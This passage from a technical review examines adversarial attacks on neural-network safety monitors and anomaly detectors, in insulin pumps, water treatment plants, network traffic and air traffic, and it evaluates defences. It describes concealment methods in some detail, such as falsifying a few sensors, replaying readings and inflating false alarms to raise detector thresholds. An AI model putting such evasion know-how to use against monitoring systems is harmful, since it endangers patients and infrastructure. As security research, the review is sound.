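Other experiments show that a change can persist in an LSTM, but the duration varies widely. In *Memory Visualization for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks in Speech Recognition* (2016), a burst of noise inserted into speech affected some LSTM cells almost to the end of the recording, but affected a GRU for only a few frames. In *A recurrent neural network without chaos* (2016), slightly different hidden states in a trained language model converged after about 70 steps when the network was receiving input.

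*Gate Initialisation versus Recurrent Dropout and Zoneout in Learning Long Dependencies* (2026) reports that, after brief training on a 45-step task, an LSTM was about a thousand times less sensitive to the first input than to the last. If that sensitivity fell by the same factor at every step, a change to the oldest reading in the monitor's much shorter six-step window would still have about 46% of the effect of the same change to the newest. If the monitor starts each window with an empty memory, as is usual, the effect could not build up for longer than those six steps.

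A direct test of accumulation would need several steps:

1. Train an MLP on all six steps, so that it reads the same values as the LSTM.
2. Alter one step at a time in each network's input and record how far the score for "unsafe" moves.
3. Alter all six steps together and compare the result with the sum of the separate effects.
4. Repeat the test with longer windows, and with random changes of the same size.

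If the six-step MLP were as vulnerable as the LSTM, the number of inputs would explain the original difference. If the LSTM were more vulnerable and the gap grew with window length, memory would be the likelier cause.

In a related test from *ARB4WM*, the benchmark of control agents, an agent called Dreamer scored 0.585 when one attack altered every video frame, 0.803 when it altered every second frame and 0.950 when it altered every fourth. Altering every fourth frame instead of every second halved the number of altered frames but cut the shortfall from a perfect score by about three quarters. This suggests that clean frames help the agent's memory recover. However, the agent's mistakes also move the machine, so some of the lasting damage may be outside the network.

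Methods that calculate how large a change a network can provably withstand might also help. *POPQORN* (2019) calculates such limits for individual steps of an LSTM's input. In *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), the guaranteed limits were smaller for early frames than for later ones. This may be because the effect of an early change accumulates, but the method's approximation errors also build up from frame to frame.

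### Adding safety rules to the training loss

To make the monitors more robust, Zhou and colleagues added medical knowledge to their training:

1. Analysts define the hazards, which are too much insulin and too little.
2. They choose the quantities that matter: glucose (BG), insulin still active in the body (IOB) and the rate of change of each.
3. They combine these conditions with the controller's four possible orders, which are to increase, decrease, stop or maintain insulin delivery, and write a rule for each dangerous combination.
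4. During training, the software checks whether any of the 12 rules matches the current window.
5. It adds a penalty when the network's prediction disagrees with the rules.

One rule covers a controller that orders more insulin when glucose is already below target and falling, and active insulin is rising:

$$(BG < BG_{\text{target}}) \wedge (BG' < 0) \wedge (IOB' > 0) \wedge \text{increase} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{too much insulin}.$$

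The symbol ∧ means "and", and a prime marks a rate of change. The training loss becomes

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{ex}} + w\,|y - I|,$$

where loss<sub>ex</sub> is the ordinary classification error, y the network's output, I equal to 1 if any rule matches and 0 otherwise, and w the weight of the rules. Suppose a rule matches, the period really was hazardous, and the network gives a 30% probability of "unsafe". With w = 0.5, the ordinary loss is 1.20 and the penalty adds 0.35. Raising the output to 90% cuts the total from 1.55 to about 0.16.

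The rules reduced robustness error by up to 54.2% on average under FGSM and up to 22.2% under noise. Their effect on F1 on unperturbed data depended on the network.

| Monitor | Glucosym | UVA-Padova |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| MLP | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| MLP trained with rules | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| LSTM | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| LSTM trained with rules | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Training with the rules lowered the LSTM's F1 in both systems and doubled the gap between its F1 and a perfect score, although the paper concludes that the rules improve robustness without sacrificing accuracy. F1 probably fell because the rules are often wrong. When a rule contradicts what happened to the patient, the penalty pulls the network away from the right answer. The weaker MLP gained more from the rules than it lost. Under FGSM, the LSTM trained with rules had the highest F1 of all the monitors, so its stability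 did not come from ignoring its inputs.

The rules probably help because most small changes to the readings don't affect whether a rule applies. If glucose is 60 mg/dL below target, changing a reading by 5 mg/dL doesn't bring it above target. The protection should be weaker near a rule's boundary. When glucose is falling by only 1 mg/dL per step, changing one reading by 2 mg/dL can make glucose appear to rise, and a network that had learned the rule closely would change its prediction too.

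FGSM is also a weak test of a defence because it takes only one step. Zhou and colleagues did try a black-box attack, computing the changes on a substitute MLP. The plain LSTM's robustness error stayed below 0.23, less than half its white-box level, and the rules cut the error to under a tenth of its original value. But this attack transferred poorly to the undefended LSTM, so the result is little evidence of how the defended one would cope with a stronger attack.

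In a later study of a different task, adding rules to the training loss gave little protection. *LogiC-Diff* (An, Stankovic and Ma, 2026) tested this on a transformer that forecasts traffic and air quality in Los Angeles. An attack with 100 steps and five restarts raised the undefended model's mean squared error from 0.154 to 0.325, and the error of the model trained with rules from 0.164 to 0.317. Adversarial training limited the error to 0.226. A system that also used the rules while running, to repair the inputs and then the forecast, limited it to 0.197. The model and rules differ from those in the insulin monitors, so the insulin result may still hold, but it needs a test against an iterative attack.

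A monitor may not need a neural network. In 2021, Zhou and colleagues fitted the rules' numerical thresholds to each patient's simulated data. This monitor had an F1 of 0.97 in the Glucosym system and 0.98 in the UVA-Padova system, while the study's LSTM had 0.88 and 0.94. The thresholds did not carry over well between patients; for one patient, using thresholds learned from other patients lowered F1 from 0.94 to 0.80. The 2022 robustness tests did not include these fitted rules.

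### Enforcing rules while the system runs

A penalty during training encourages a network to follow a rule but can't guarantee that it will after training. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) describes a stricter approach, in which fixed software checks every dose that a language model proposes. The software caps active insulin and blocks extra doses when, for example, glucose is below 100 mg/dL and falling by more than 2 mg/dL per minute. The model can't override these limits, but false glucose readings could prevent the software from blocking a dose under the glucose rule.

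Checking every dose doesn't prevent all harm, even without an attack. In *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025), a controller with such checks left simulated patients with blood glucose below 70 mg/dL 8.83% of the time.

KnowSafe uses rules both in training and while the system runs, and it both detects and corrects dangerous insulin orders. Two LSTM-based networks forecast the patient's state over the next 30 minutes and the next two hours. If either forecast puts glucose outside the range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, a planning algorithm searches for a safe path back that respects limits on how fast glucose can change. Another network then computes the insulin orders needed to follow it.

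The researchers compared KnowSafe with LSTM-RRT, which has the same network architecture and a similar planner but no rules. They reran 6,545 simulations that had led to hazards, this time with an attacker who knew the safety system's design and parameters and stopped interfering whenever continuing would set off an alarm. KnowSafe kept glucose in the safe range in every simulation, while LSTM-RRT failed to do so in 2,958 of them (45.2%).

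The attacker's caution partly explains KnowSafe's perfect result. When the attacker did not try to hide, KnowSafe succeeded in 92.8% of cases and LSTM-RRT in 52.7%. Hiding made the attacks less effective against KnowSafe because it sounds the alarm early, so an attacker who stops before every alarm can do little. LSTM-RRT failed about as often either way, so stealth is not the main reason for its 45.2%.

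It is also hard to tell which use of the rules matters most. Without the rules, only 3% to 32% of the planner's paths stayed within the limits on glucose and active insulin. A version that kept the rules in training but dropped the planner succeeded in 88.5% of the ordinary attacks. Most of KnowSafe's advantage over LSTM-RRT may therefore come from using the rules in training, or from avoiding the unrestricted planner's impossible paths.

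These attacks interfered with the controller, and the researchers assumed that the safety system received true sensor readings, so none of the attacks used adversarial examples against the safety system's own networks. In a separate test, the researchers falsified the readings and added a detector that compares each reading with a forecast and sums the errors over time. KnowSafe's success rate fell only from 92.8% to 88.7%. The readings were either changed sharply for a short time or shifted slightly for a long time. Unlike the FGSM attacks on the 2022 monitors, this test did not use the networks' gradients to choose the changes.

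## Intrusion and anomaly detectors in water plants, networks and air traffic

KnowSafe checks its glucose readings by comparing each one with a forecast and adding up the errors. Researchers and security companies use the same idea to look for intruders in industrial plants. A recurrent network learns how the plant normally behaves and predicts the next measurements, and the system raises an alarm if the predictions stay wrong. The method needs no examples of attacks, which are hard to collect without damaging the plant (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019, *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*).

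An intruder who is damaging a plant must keep the measurements that reach the detector consistent with its predictions, whereas someone attacking an electricity forecast wants the prediction to be wrong.

### From prediction error to alarm

The gap between a measurement and its prediction is called the residual. One large residual may be only noise, so most detectors wait for the errors to persist. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, attacked a detector that adds up ten time steps for each sensor:

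$$A_t=\sum_{s=t-9}^{t}\max(0,\; r_s-\mu-\sigma), \qquad \text{alarm if } A_t>\theta.$$

Here r is the residual, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that sensor's residuals in normal operation, and θ is the alarm threshold. A second sum does the same for readings that are too low. A single sensor over its threshold triggers an alarm.

For example, an intruder might open a tank's inlet valve to make it overflow, so that the level rises by 0.5 mm a second. If the intruder freezes the reported level at 600 mm, the flow meter still shows water coming in. The detector therefore predicts a rise, and every reading is 0.5 mm below the prediction. With μ = 0, σ = 0.1 and θ = 3, the sum passes the threshold after eight seconds. Reporting the true level would cause no residual at first, but the level would soon leave its normal range. The intruder has to falsify the flow meter as well to hide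 the overflow for long.

Setting the threshold is a compromise between missed attacks and false alarms. Erba and colleagues attacked a detector whose threshold is the 99.5th percentile of its errors on normal data. In a plant that records once a second, about 432 normal readings a day would exceed that threshold. The detector therefore averages the error over time (one minute in one of their tests) before deciding whether to raise an alarm.

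*Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes how an attacker can raise or lower the prediction error J. Raising J, as FGSM does by default, causes false alarms. Lowering J hides a real attack, and in principle the attacker can do this by subtracting FGSM's change instead of adding it.

Hiding from the detector is harder than that suggests, because the detector uses each false reading twice. It compares the reading with its last prediction, then uses it to make the next one. Adjusting a whole series of readings therefore changes both the predictions and the values they are compared with. Zizzo and colleagues found that following the gradient often increased the error for this reason, and that adjusting one flow sensor's readings in the opposite direction worked better. Their attack worked only once they checked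 how far each adjustment could safely go.

### Hiding sabotage in a water treatment plant

For their 2020 study, Zizzo and colleagues at Imperial College London and Airbus used data from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working plant in Singapore that researchers use for security tests. The records cover seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 acts of sabotage, some meant to overflow or empty tanks and others to burst pipes or stop filtration. Two pairs ran back to back, so the researchers counted each pair as one, for a total of 34.

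The detector is an LSTM with four layers of 512 units. It monitors flows, water levels, pumps and valves, but not the chemistry of the water. The researchers left out the chemical sensors because some of the readings drifted so far between the two periods that normal operation would have set off alarms.

The attacker in this study can change the data from a limited number of sensors and actuators (pumps and valves) by any amount. They also know the LSTM, its thresholds and how the plant will behave throughout the sabotage, apart from random sensor noise.

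In the simpler of two methods, the attacker reports the LSTM's prediction as the next reading, which makes that sensor's residual zero. The attacker needs a copy of the LSTM but no model of the plant. This method isn't designed to prevent alarms on other sensors, so the second method chooses false readings that keep the residuals low on every sensor.

| | Continuous sensors only | Sensors, pumps and valves |
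|---|---|---|
| Data streams monitored | 12 | 26 |
| Acts of sabotage detected, out of 34 | 24 | 29 |
| Detected acts that the attack hid | 23 | 27 |
| Average number of streams falsified | 2.87 | 3.74 |
| Still hidden from a retrained detector | 18 of 23 | 15 of 27 |

The average of 2.87 falsified sensors covers two quite different groups. Hiding sabotage that had set off alarms on fewer than six sensors took 1.4 falsified sensors on average, and hiding the rest took 5.63. These averages imply that 15 of the 23 hidden acts were in the first group. The attacker failed three times, once with continuous sensors and twice with mixed data, because of sensor noise it could not foresee.

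Because the attacker could change these readings by any amount, they are as much falsified data as adversarial examples, and falsifying every sensor would fool any detector. The result is informative because the attacker needed to falsify so few. One act of sabotage, meant to empty a tank, set off alarms on two level sensors and two flow sensors. Falsifying a single level sensor stopped all four alarms. The other three sensors were still sending true readings, but the false level had changed the LSTM's predictions for them.

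That could be a fault in the LSTM, or it could be reasonable, because the plant switches pumps according to tank levels and a flow that is odd at one level may be normal at another. Zizzo and colleagues did not try to separate the two explanations. A simple water balance would help, since inflow and outflow determine how a tank's level changes. If the false level broke that balance and the LSTM still accepted it, the fault would be in the LSTM.

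The attacker had not seen the retrained detector, but it had the same architecture and training data as the original. The researchers call this black-box knowledge, although it is closer to grey-box.

Fault classifiers, which name the type of fault instead of raising an alarm, may take even less tampering to fool. In *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022) changed only one variable. On data from the Tennessee–Eastman chemical process, their attack succeeded nearly as often as the strongest comparable attack on all the variables.

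### What physics and plant rules rule out

The easiest way to hide sabotage is to replay old readings from a normal day. Zizzo and colleagues found replay much less efficient than their own attack. With mixed data, replay required falsifying 10.26 streams on average and failed to hide six acts of sabotage. An attacker who could replay readings only from the continuous sensors hid just two acts.

Erba and colleagues found a stronger version of this on simulated data from a water network with 43 sensors. Replaying every sensor reduced the detector's recall from 0.60 to zero. Replaying fewer than 40 made the sabotage easier to detect than not concealing it, because old readings from some sensors were inconsistent with live readings from the rest. The paper generalises this to any attacker who controls less than 95% of a system, but on its other data set, from a real water distribution testbed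 called WADI with 82 monitored sensors, replaying three or more well-chosen sensors lowered recall.

They also tested a more realistic restriction, in which the attacker controls only the sensors wired to one of the plant's controllers. On WADI, they attacked an autoencoder, a network that compresses or expands its input and tries to reproduce it. An attacker with full knowledge of this detector cut its recall from 0.68 to 0.12. A black-box attacker, who lacked that knowledge and trained a separate network on normal readings to make abnormal ones look ordinary, cut it to 0.36. On the simulated data, the researchers also tested the black-box attack on an LSTM detector, and it was more effective at hiding abnormal readings from the LSTM than from the autoencoder or a CNN.

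In a live test on WADI, the autoencoder detected four of five acts of sabotage, but none when the researchers altered the sensor readings as they arrived. This shows that the alterations can be computed in real time, with the black-box method taking about 5 milliseconds per reading. The test is weaker evidence about the detector's robustness, because the attacker controlled every sensor and simply replaying recorded normal readings would probably have worked as well.

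Real plants also have fixed rules, which a gradient does not capture. SWaT has 23, including one that requires a tank's inlet valve to be open within 12 seconds of the level falling to 500 mm. Jia and colleagues attacked an LSTM detector on SWaT with a version of FGSM that could also flip pumps and valves, and found that rule checkers could easily detect such an attack. They then searched for combinations of pump and valve states that would pass, using only the rule checker's yes-or-no output. The final attack evaded the rule checks and still cut the accuracy of the SWaT and WADI detectors by more than 50% on average.

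Accuracy is hard to interpret here because the attack altered normal data to trigger alarms and sabotage data to avoid them. In a SWaT test that altered sensors and actuators together, the detector still caught most of the sabotage (recall was 0.84), so most of the lost accuracy probably came from false alarms. The rules offer little protection against changes to sensors alone because they depend mainly on pump and valve states, and a small change in a level reading seldom affects them.

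In Zizzo and colleagues' study, the false readings go to the detector while the plant's controllers receive other data. The attacker faces a stricter physical limit if both receive the same readings, because the false values must then carry out the sabotage and still look normal. Zizzo and colleagues cite earlier work by Kravchik and Shabtai, who imposed this condition when attacking an autoencoder and found no effective attack, even with full knowledge of the detector and the plant's future states.

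### Packets that still have to work

Network protocols restrict an attacker in a similar way. *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs* (Hartl, Bachl and colleagues, 2019) studies a three-layer LSTM that reads a connection packet by packet and decides after each one whether it is part of an attack. The LSTM is a classifier trained on labelled attacks, so an attacker has no prediction error to keep low. Its inputs are port numbers, the protocol, packet length, the time since the previous packet, the direction of travel and the TCP flags, which are control bits that open, acknowledge and close a connection. It doesn't read the contents of packets, which are usually encrypted.

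An attacker who altered the flags could violate the protocol and break the connection. Hartl and colleagues therefore allowed changes to only two features, and only upwards:

- Packets may become longer but not shorter, because a shorter packet would carry less information.
- Gaps between packets may grow but not shrink, because data can't always travel faster than it did.

The attacker can usually alter only the packets they send. Botnets and backdoors are exceptions, since the attacker controls both ends of the connection.

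Within these limits, the researchers made about 80% of attack connections look harmless with modest changes. They aimed for 55% confidence that the traffic was harmless, slightly past the classifier's boundary, because network delays would disturb the timing. FGSM did worst of the three methods they tried. Small changes were enough to disguise one slow denial-of-service attack, which ties up a web server, even though the LSTM easily recognised the unmodified version. Port scans against a firewall were the hardest to disguise, with recall never below 66%.

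The two features that the attacker could change contributed little to the LSTM's accuracy. In a version trained to cope with missing inputs, leaving out the gaps between packets caused no measurable loss of accuracy, and leaving out packet length reduced accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Leaving out the destination port, which the attacker could not change, reduced it by 2.5 points. An analyst who ranked the features by importance would therefore have overlooked the two that the attacker could change.

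This suggests removing both features as a simple defence, since the attacker would then have nothing left to change under the study's rules. Removing them lowered accuracy per connection from 99.7% to 99.3%, raising errors from three to seven per thousand connections. Accuracy per packet fell from 99.1% to 96.7%, so the detector would recognise some attacks later. Removing the features only for packets travelling towards the victim reduces accuracy less, but botnets could still evade the detector.

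This LSTM also differs from forecasters, which tend to depend most on recent readings. The first few packets usually determined its output, and later ones had little effect, so an attacker would have to disguise a connection from its start.

Hartl and colleagues computed their changes on stored traffic and did not send the altered packets. Their rules keep a connection valid but don't ensure that the attack still does harm. For example, longer gaps between packets weaken a flood of requests.

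In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) found that small timing shifts alone also weakened three non-recurrent detectors on industrial traffic, but only for connections with enough packets.

### Detectors that flag everything

Many published attacks on anomaly detectors do the opposite, sometimes unintentionally. Tariq, Le and Woo (2022), in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, ran FGSM and PGD against three detectors, two of them recurrent. MSCRED is a convolutional recurrent network that reconstructs its input, and CLMPPCA uses a convolutional LSTM to predict measurements from the Korean satellite KOMPSAT-5. The third, MTAD-GAT, relies mainly on graph attention, which learns how strongly sensors and time steps are related.

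No reading moved by more than 0.1, on data scaled to a standard deviation of 1. PGD multiplied CLMPPCA's prediction error by between 5 and 42 across the satellite's ten subsystems. (The paper's text gives the maximum as twenty, but its table contradicts this.) Changes computed on a simpler substitute network still multiplied the error by between 2 and 26. MTAD-GAT was more robust, with its F1 falling from between 0.89 and 1.00 to between 0.67 and 0.78, depending on the data set.

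Tariq and colleagues report that MSCRED classified everything as an anomaly under attack, but the recall of 0.50 and precision of 0.49 they give don't match this. Only 1.1% of its data was anomalous, so a detector that flagged everything would have a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.01. A detector that flagged nothing would get almost exactly the reported numbers if recall and precision were averaged over the normal and anomalous classes. The plotted anomaly scores do lie above the threshold throughout, so the error is probably in the calculation of recall and precision.

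The Korea Aerospace Research Institute was using CLMPPCA as the satellite's detector when Tariq and colleagues reported the weakness. CLMPPCA's developers reproduced the attack on the working system, which then went offline while they looked for a defence, even though no hostile attacker was involved.

### False positions in air traffic

Aircraft broadcast their position, altitude, speed and heading through Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). The messages are neither encrypted nor authenticated, so someone with a suitable radio can send false ones. In *Adversarial Attacks against Deep-Learning-Based Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Models*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked four detectors that look for false messages. The LSTM and GRU detectors predict the next values, while the LSTM encoder-decoder and the variational autoencoder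 compress a series and try to reconstruct it. All four set their alarm thresholds from their errors on normal flights.

The researchers trained the detectors on 50 real flights and tested them on 40 others, all recorded every ten seconds. They replaced the second half of each test flight with simulated anomalies, such as scattered positions, a slow drift in altitude or a vanished track. They compared FGSM and BIM, at ε = 0.05, with their own method at the same ε, which averages the gradient over neighbouring time steps and adds momentum. The table shows the share of normal readings that set off an alarm and the share of anomalies that each recurrent detector missed.

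| Detector | False alarms, no attack | FGSM | BIM | New method | Missed, no attack | Missed, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 9.1% | 52.1% | 85.1% | 94.5% | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| GRU | 9.0% | 50.3% | 83.4% | 92.8% | 10.9% | 2.8% |
| Encoder-decoder | 7.9% | 36.0% | 67.4% | 91.0% | 8.6% | 3.6% |

Luo and colleagues' attack made real anomalies easier to detect because all three of its methods increase the prediction or reconstruction error, which pushes both normal and anomalous readings over the threshold. An attacker who wanted to hide a false aircraft would reduce the error instead. Luo and colleagues mention this possible aim but report no attack designed for it, so their low rate of missed anomalies is not evidence that the detectors resist concealment.

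Also, some of these alarms are arguably correct. If the altitude scale runs from 0 to 12,000 metres, ε = 0.05 allows an error of 600 metres, twice the usual vertical separation between airliners. The detector is meant to find tampered broadcasts, which these were, and an accurate one should flag changes of that size. The satellite case is different because CLMPPCA is meant to find faults in the satellite, and altering the data doesn't create a fault.

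The new method is also difficult to use live because it averages gradients over the six readings on either side of the current one. At ten-second intervals, the later six require a minute of data that doesn't exist yet. Luo and colleagues describe the attack as fast enough for real time, but they measured only the computing time.

The detectors were not very reliable even without an attack. At one reading every ten seconds, a false alarm rate of 9% means a false alarm about every two minutes for each aircraft. Under attack, the alarm is almost continuous. Luo and colleagues warn that pilots or controllers who believed it might change an aircraft's route, altitude or speed, or even make an emergency landing. Ground stations can check a suspicious position independently by comparing when the signal reaches each of them, but this takes several stations and costs more.

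### Why false alarms help an intruder

Operators may also disbelieve a real alarm. During Erba and colleagues' live test, the detector raised two false alarms in seven hours of normal operation, or about seven a day. At that rate, a plant with one real intrusion a year would have about 2,500 false alarms for every true one, even if no one attacked the detector. Ordinary faults can also cause false alarms. Hojjati and Armanfard (2026) note in *ARTA* that brief noise or the partial failure of a sensor can make anomaly scores jump. When an attacker causes more false alarms, staff can therefore blame ordinary faults.

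The natural response to false alarms is to raise the threshold, which makes the next intrusion harder to detect. In the SWaT data, the plant took a long time to settle after some acts of sabotage, and alarms during the recovery counted as false, which unintentionally pushed the thresholds up. Zizzo and colleagues excluded these periods to test their attack against a stronger detector. An intruder could raise the thresholds deliberately by causing weeks of false alarms before the real sabotage, although none of these researchers tested that. Corrupting the training data can also distort what a detector learns as normal. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compares eleven detectors on SWaT under this kind of attack.

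*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) gives some idea of how much a higher detection threshold might help an attacker. The attacker has to spoil a forecast without setting off a detector. One detector, a CNN, gives four or five false alarms a month, and a simpler one gives two or three a year. The attacker did more damage against the simpler detector, and the paper attributes the difference to the CNN's design. But the CNN's threshold also allowed about twenty times as many false alarms, which may explain part of its advantage.

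## Training, smoothing and certifying predictors against attack

A defence can also work on the predictor itself, so that false readings do less damage if they get past the detector. Zhou and colleagues tried this when they added safety rules to the training of insulin monitors. The most common method is adversarial training, which replaces the ordinary training goal with a harder one:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

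Here θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the change to the input and J for the error. The inner part searches for the worst permitted change to each window, and the outer part fits the weights to the altered windows:

1. Take a batch of windows with their correct answers.
2. Use FGSM, BIM or PGD on the current network to find changes that raise its error.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the error on the altered windows, keeping the original answers.
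4. Repeat with new changes, because the old ones were aimed at the old weights.

Training on altered inputs with their original answers makes sense only if the alterations are too small to change the correct answers. An engine model trained this way with ε = 0.3 would learn to ignore shifts of 30% of a sensor's range, including those caused by real wear.

### Old examples and fresh attacks

A version that needs less computation generates the altered windows once, on the ordinary network, and adds them to the training data. Researchers sometimes test the retrained network on old examples too, which can be very misleading. Suppose three sensors measure the same temperature, and a forecast is a weighted sum of their readings, with weights adding up to 1. The undefended model has weights of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.2, so an attacker raises the first two readings by ε and lowers the third.

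| Model | Weights | Shift from old examples | Shift from a fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.9, 0.3, −0.2 | 1.4ε | 1.4ε |
| Retrained, version A | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0 | 1.0ε |
| Retrained, version B | 0.8, −0.3, 0.5 | 0 | 1.6ε |

Both retrained models look immune to the old adversarial examples, but Version A is more robust than the model it replaced, while Version B is more vulnerable. No model of this kind can do better than 1.0ε, because raising all three readings by ε looks exactly like a real rise in temperature.

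### Household electricity and failing hard disks

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* tests adversarial training on two LSTMs. The first forecasts power use in the household that Mode and Hoque studied, from a single day's average readings. If the hidden and cell states start at zero, as is usual, the forget gate and the recurrent weights have no effect on a one-step input, so this experiment effectively tests a feed-forward network.

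The second estimates how many days remain before a hard disk fails. The data come from the storage company Backblaze, which published nine years of the health readings that disks record about themselves. One LSTM compresses five days of readings from a Seagate disk model, and another turns the result into an estimate for each day.

The limit ranged from 0.05 to 0.25 for electricity, on data scaled from 0 to 1. For disks it ranged from 3 to 11 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 1% to 4% of the range. The table gives the RMSE before and after the researchers added adversarial examples to the training data.

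| | Electricity, FGSM | Electricity, BIM | Disks, FGSM | Disks, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no attack | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Original, smallest limit | 0.117 | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.134 |
| Original, largest limit | 0.375 | 0.458 | 0.298 | 0.361 |
| Retrained, no attack | 0.076 | 0.080 | 0.021 | 0.013 |
| Retrained, altered data | 0.085 | 0.095 | 0.031 | 0.013 |

The paper's main claim is that the defence cut RMSE by 72.41% for electricity and 94.81% for disks. Those figures compare the original network's average error under BIM with the retrained network's error on unaltered data. Using the retrained network's error on altered data instead gives reductions of about 67% for electricity and about 95% for disks. More seriously, the paper doesn't state whether the researchers computed new changes against the retrained networks, or which limit the altered test data used.

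The disk result is suspiciously good. Retraining also cut the error on clean data by 82%, whereas adversarial training usually reduces accuracy somewhat. The data set seems to contain only the last five days of disks that failed, labelled 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If every window lined up with those five days, a network could give the same countdown for every disk and always be right. Such a network would resist any attack but couldn't tell a failing disk from a healthy one. Testing on healthy disks would show whether this had happened. The attack also had little practical effect if the errors are in days, since the worst one, 0.361, is less than nine hours.

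The second defence disturbs the gradients inside each layer during training so that the network learns to tolerate internal errors. It did worse than the first, with an RMSE that ended between 0.097 and 0.101 for electricity. For disks, the two versions based on FGSM ended at 0.142 and 0.146, which is higher than the original network's error under the weakest FGSM attack.

### Seven architectures compared

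Galib and Bashyal (2023), in *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models*, applied the same three attacks and adversarial training to seven kinds of network: a plain recurrent network, a GRU, an LSTM, a stacked LSTM, a CNN-LSTM, a convolutional LSTM and a CNN. In the five regression tasks, each network read 23 steps of a series and predicted the next. The table shows RMSE for FGSM on three of these tasks.

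| Data | LSTM: clean | Attacked | Retrained | GRU: clean | Attacked | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power consumption | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Humidity | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Hurricane intensity | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

Galib and Bashyal tested the retrained networks only on the "original perturbed testing data", not on new examples crafted against them. The recovery on power consumption is therefore weak evidence of robustness. The failures are more informative, because a network that fails on the old examples will probably fail on new ones too. On the hurricane data, the LSTM barely recovered from FGSM, and its error on the PGD examples rose from 0.28 to 0.30 after retraining.

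Galib and Bashyal conclude that the GRU and the plain recurrent network are the most vulnerable, and that the LSTM and GRU recover slightly better than the rest. But they chose ε between 0.1 and 0.3 depending on the model, so a network may look more vulnerable only because it was attacked with a larger ε. Different settings may also explain why FGSM did almost three times as much damage as BIM to the LSTM on power consumption. Otherwise, that result would suggest that BIM, the iterative attack, was run badly.

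The temperature and wind-speed tables also seem to contain a copying error. For four of the seven networks, both tables list the same clean error and the same errors under all three attacks. Sixteen matching numbers from two different data sets are very unlikely to be a coincidence, even at two decimal places.

### Spoiling one forecast through other series

In *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) showed that an attacker can spoil the forecast for one electricity customer by altering only other customers' data. They attacked DeepVAR, a multivariate version of the LSTM forecaster DeepAR. The model read 96 hours of data on ten customers and forecast the next 24 hours.

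The attacker picks a false forecast, such as half or double the original, and looks for changes δ that bring the average forecast close to it:

$$\min_\delta \big\|\mathbb{E}[\chi(z)\mid x+\delta] - t_{\text{adv}}\big\|^2, \qquad |\delta_{i,t}| \le \eta, \quad \text{at most } \kappa \text{ series changed}.$$

Here z is the forecast, χ picks out the part under attack (the first customer's demand in the last hour) and t<sub>adv</sub> is the attacker's goal. Trying every combination of κ series would take too long in large problems, so the method takes a shortcut:

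1. Start with no changes.
2. Draw random forecasts from the model and compute the gradient through the draws, using the reparametrisation that Dang-Nhu and colleagues applied to DeepAR.
3. Move the readings a small step towards the false forecast, and cut back any change larger than η.
4. Repeat for a set number of rounds.
5. Add up the absolute changes to each series, leaving out the target customer's.
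6. Keep the changes to the κ series with the largest totals, and undo the rest.

Undoing changes at the end is wasteful because the remaining changes were computed to work together with the ones removed. A second version avoids this by learning, for each series, the probability of altering it and what the changes should look like, then drawing an attack at random. Attacks alter at most κ series on average, but a single attack can alter more.

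Liu and colleagues measured damage with the weighted quantile loss, which scores the whole spread of a probabilistic forecast. For the median alone, it is the total absolute error divided by the total of the true values. Changing one other customer's data raised the loss from 0.285 to 0.341, or 20%. Changing five raised it by 102%, and the random version of the attack raised it by 214%. On road traffic data, changing up to three series with the first method did not increase the loss, although changing all the others doubled it.

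The paper calls these changes imperceptible, but η was half the largest past reading. If that maximum covers all ten customers, as the formula suggests, a small customer's demand could change by many times its normal level. Neighbouring customers share weather and holidays, so a good forecaster should respond when half of them appear to use far more power. Much of this attack therefore amounts to feeding the forecaster false data. The researchers did not test random changes of the same size, which would have shown how much the choice of direction adds to the attack's effect.

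In one comparison, the direction did matter. Liu and colleagues also computed changes to the fifth customer's series using a DeepAR model that read only that series, then fed the altered series to DeepVAR. The loss rose by 0.034, compared with 0.102 when they computed the changes on DeepVAR itself. An attacker therefore gains from knowing how the forecaster links the series. For an operator, guarding only the most important customer's meter isn't enough.

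### Averaging over noisy copies

Liu and colleagues tested three defences. The simplest trains the model on noisy data. The second, randomised smoothing, also adds noise when the model is in use:

$$g_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[z(x+e)\big], \qquad e \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The software makes many copies of the input table, adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to every reading, runs the forecaster on each copy and averages the results. An attack shifts the centre of this cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small, the clouds before and after the attack overlap almost completely, so the forecaster receives nearly the same collection of inputs.

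This overlap gives a guarantee that holds for any forecaster and any method of attack. For every level r, Liu and colleagues prove that

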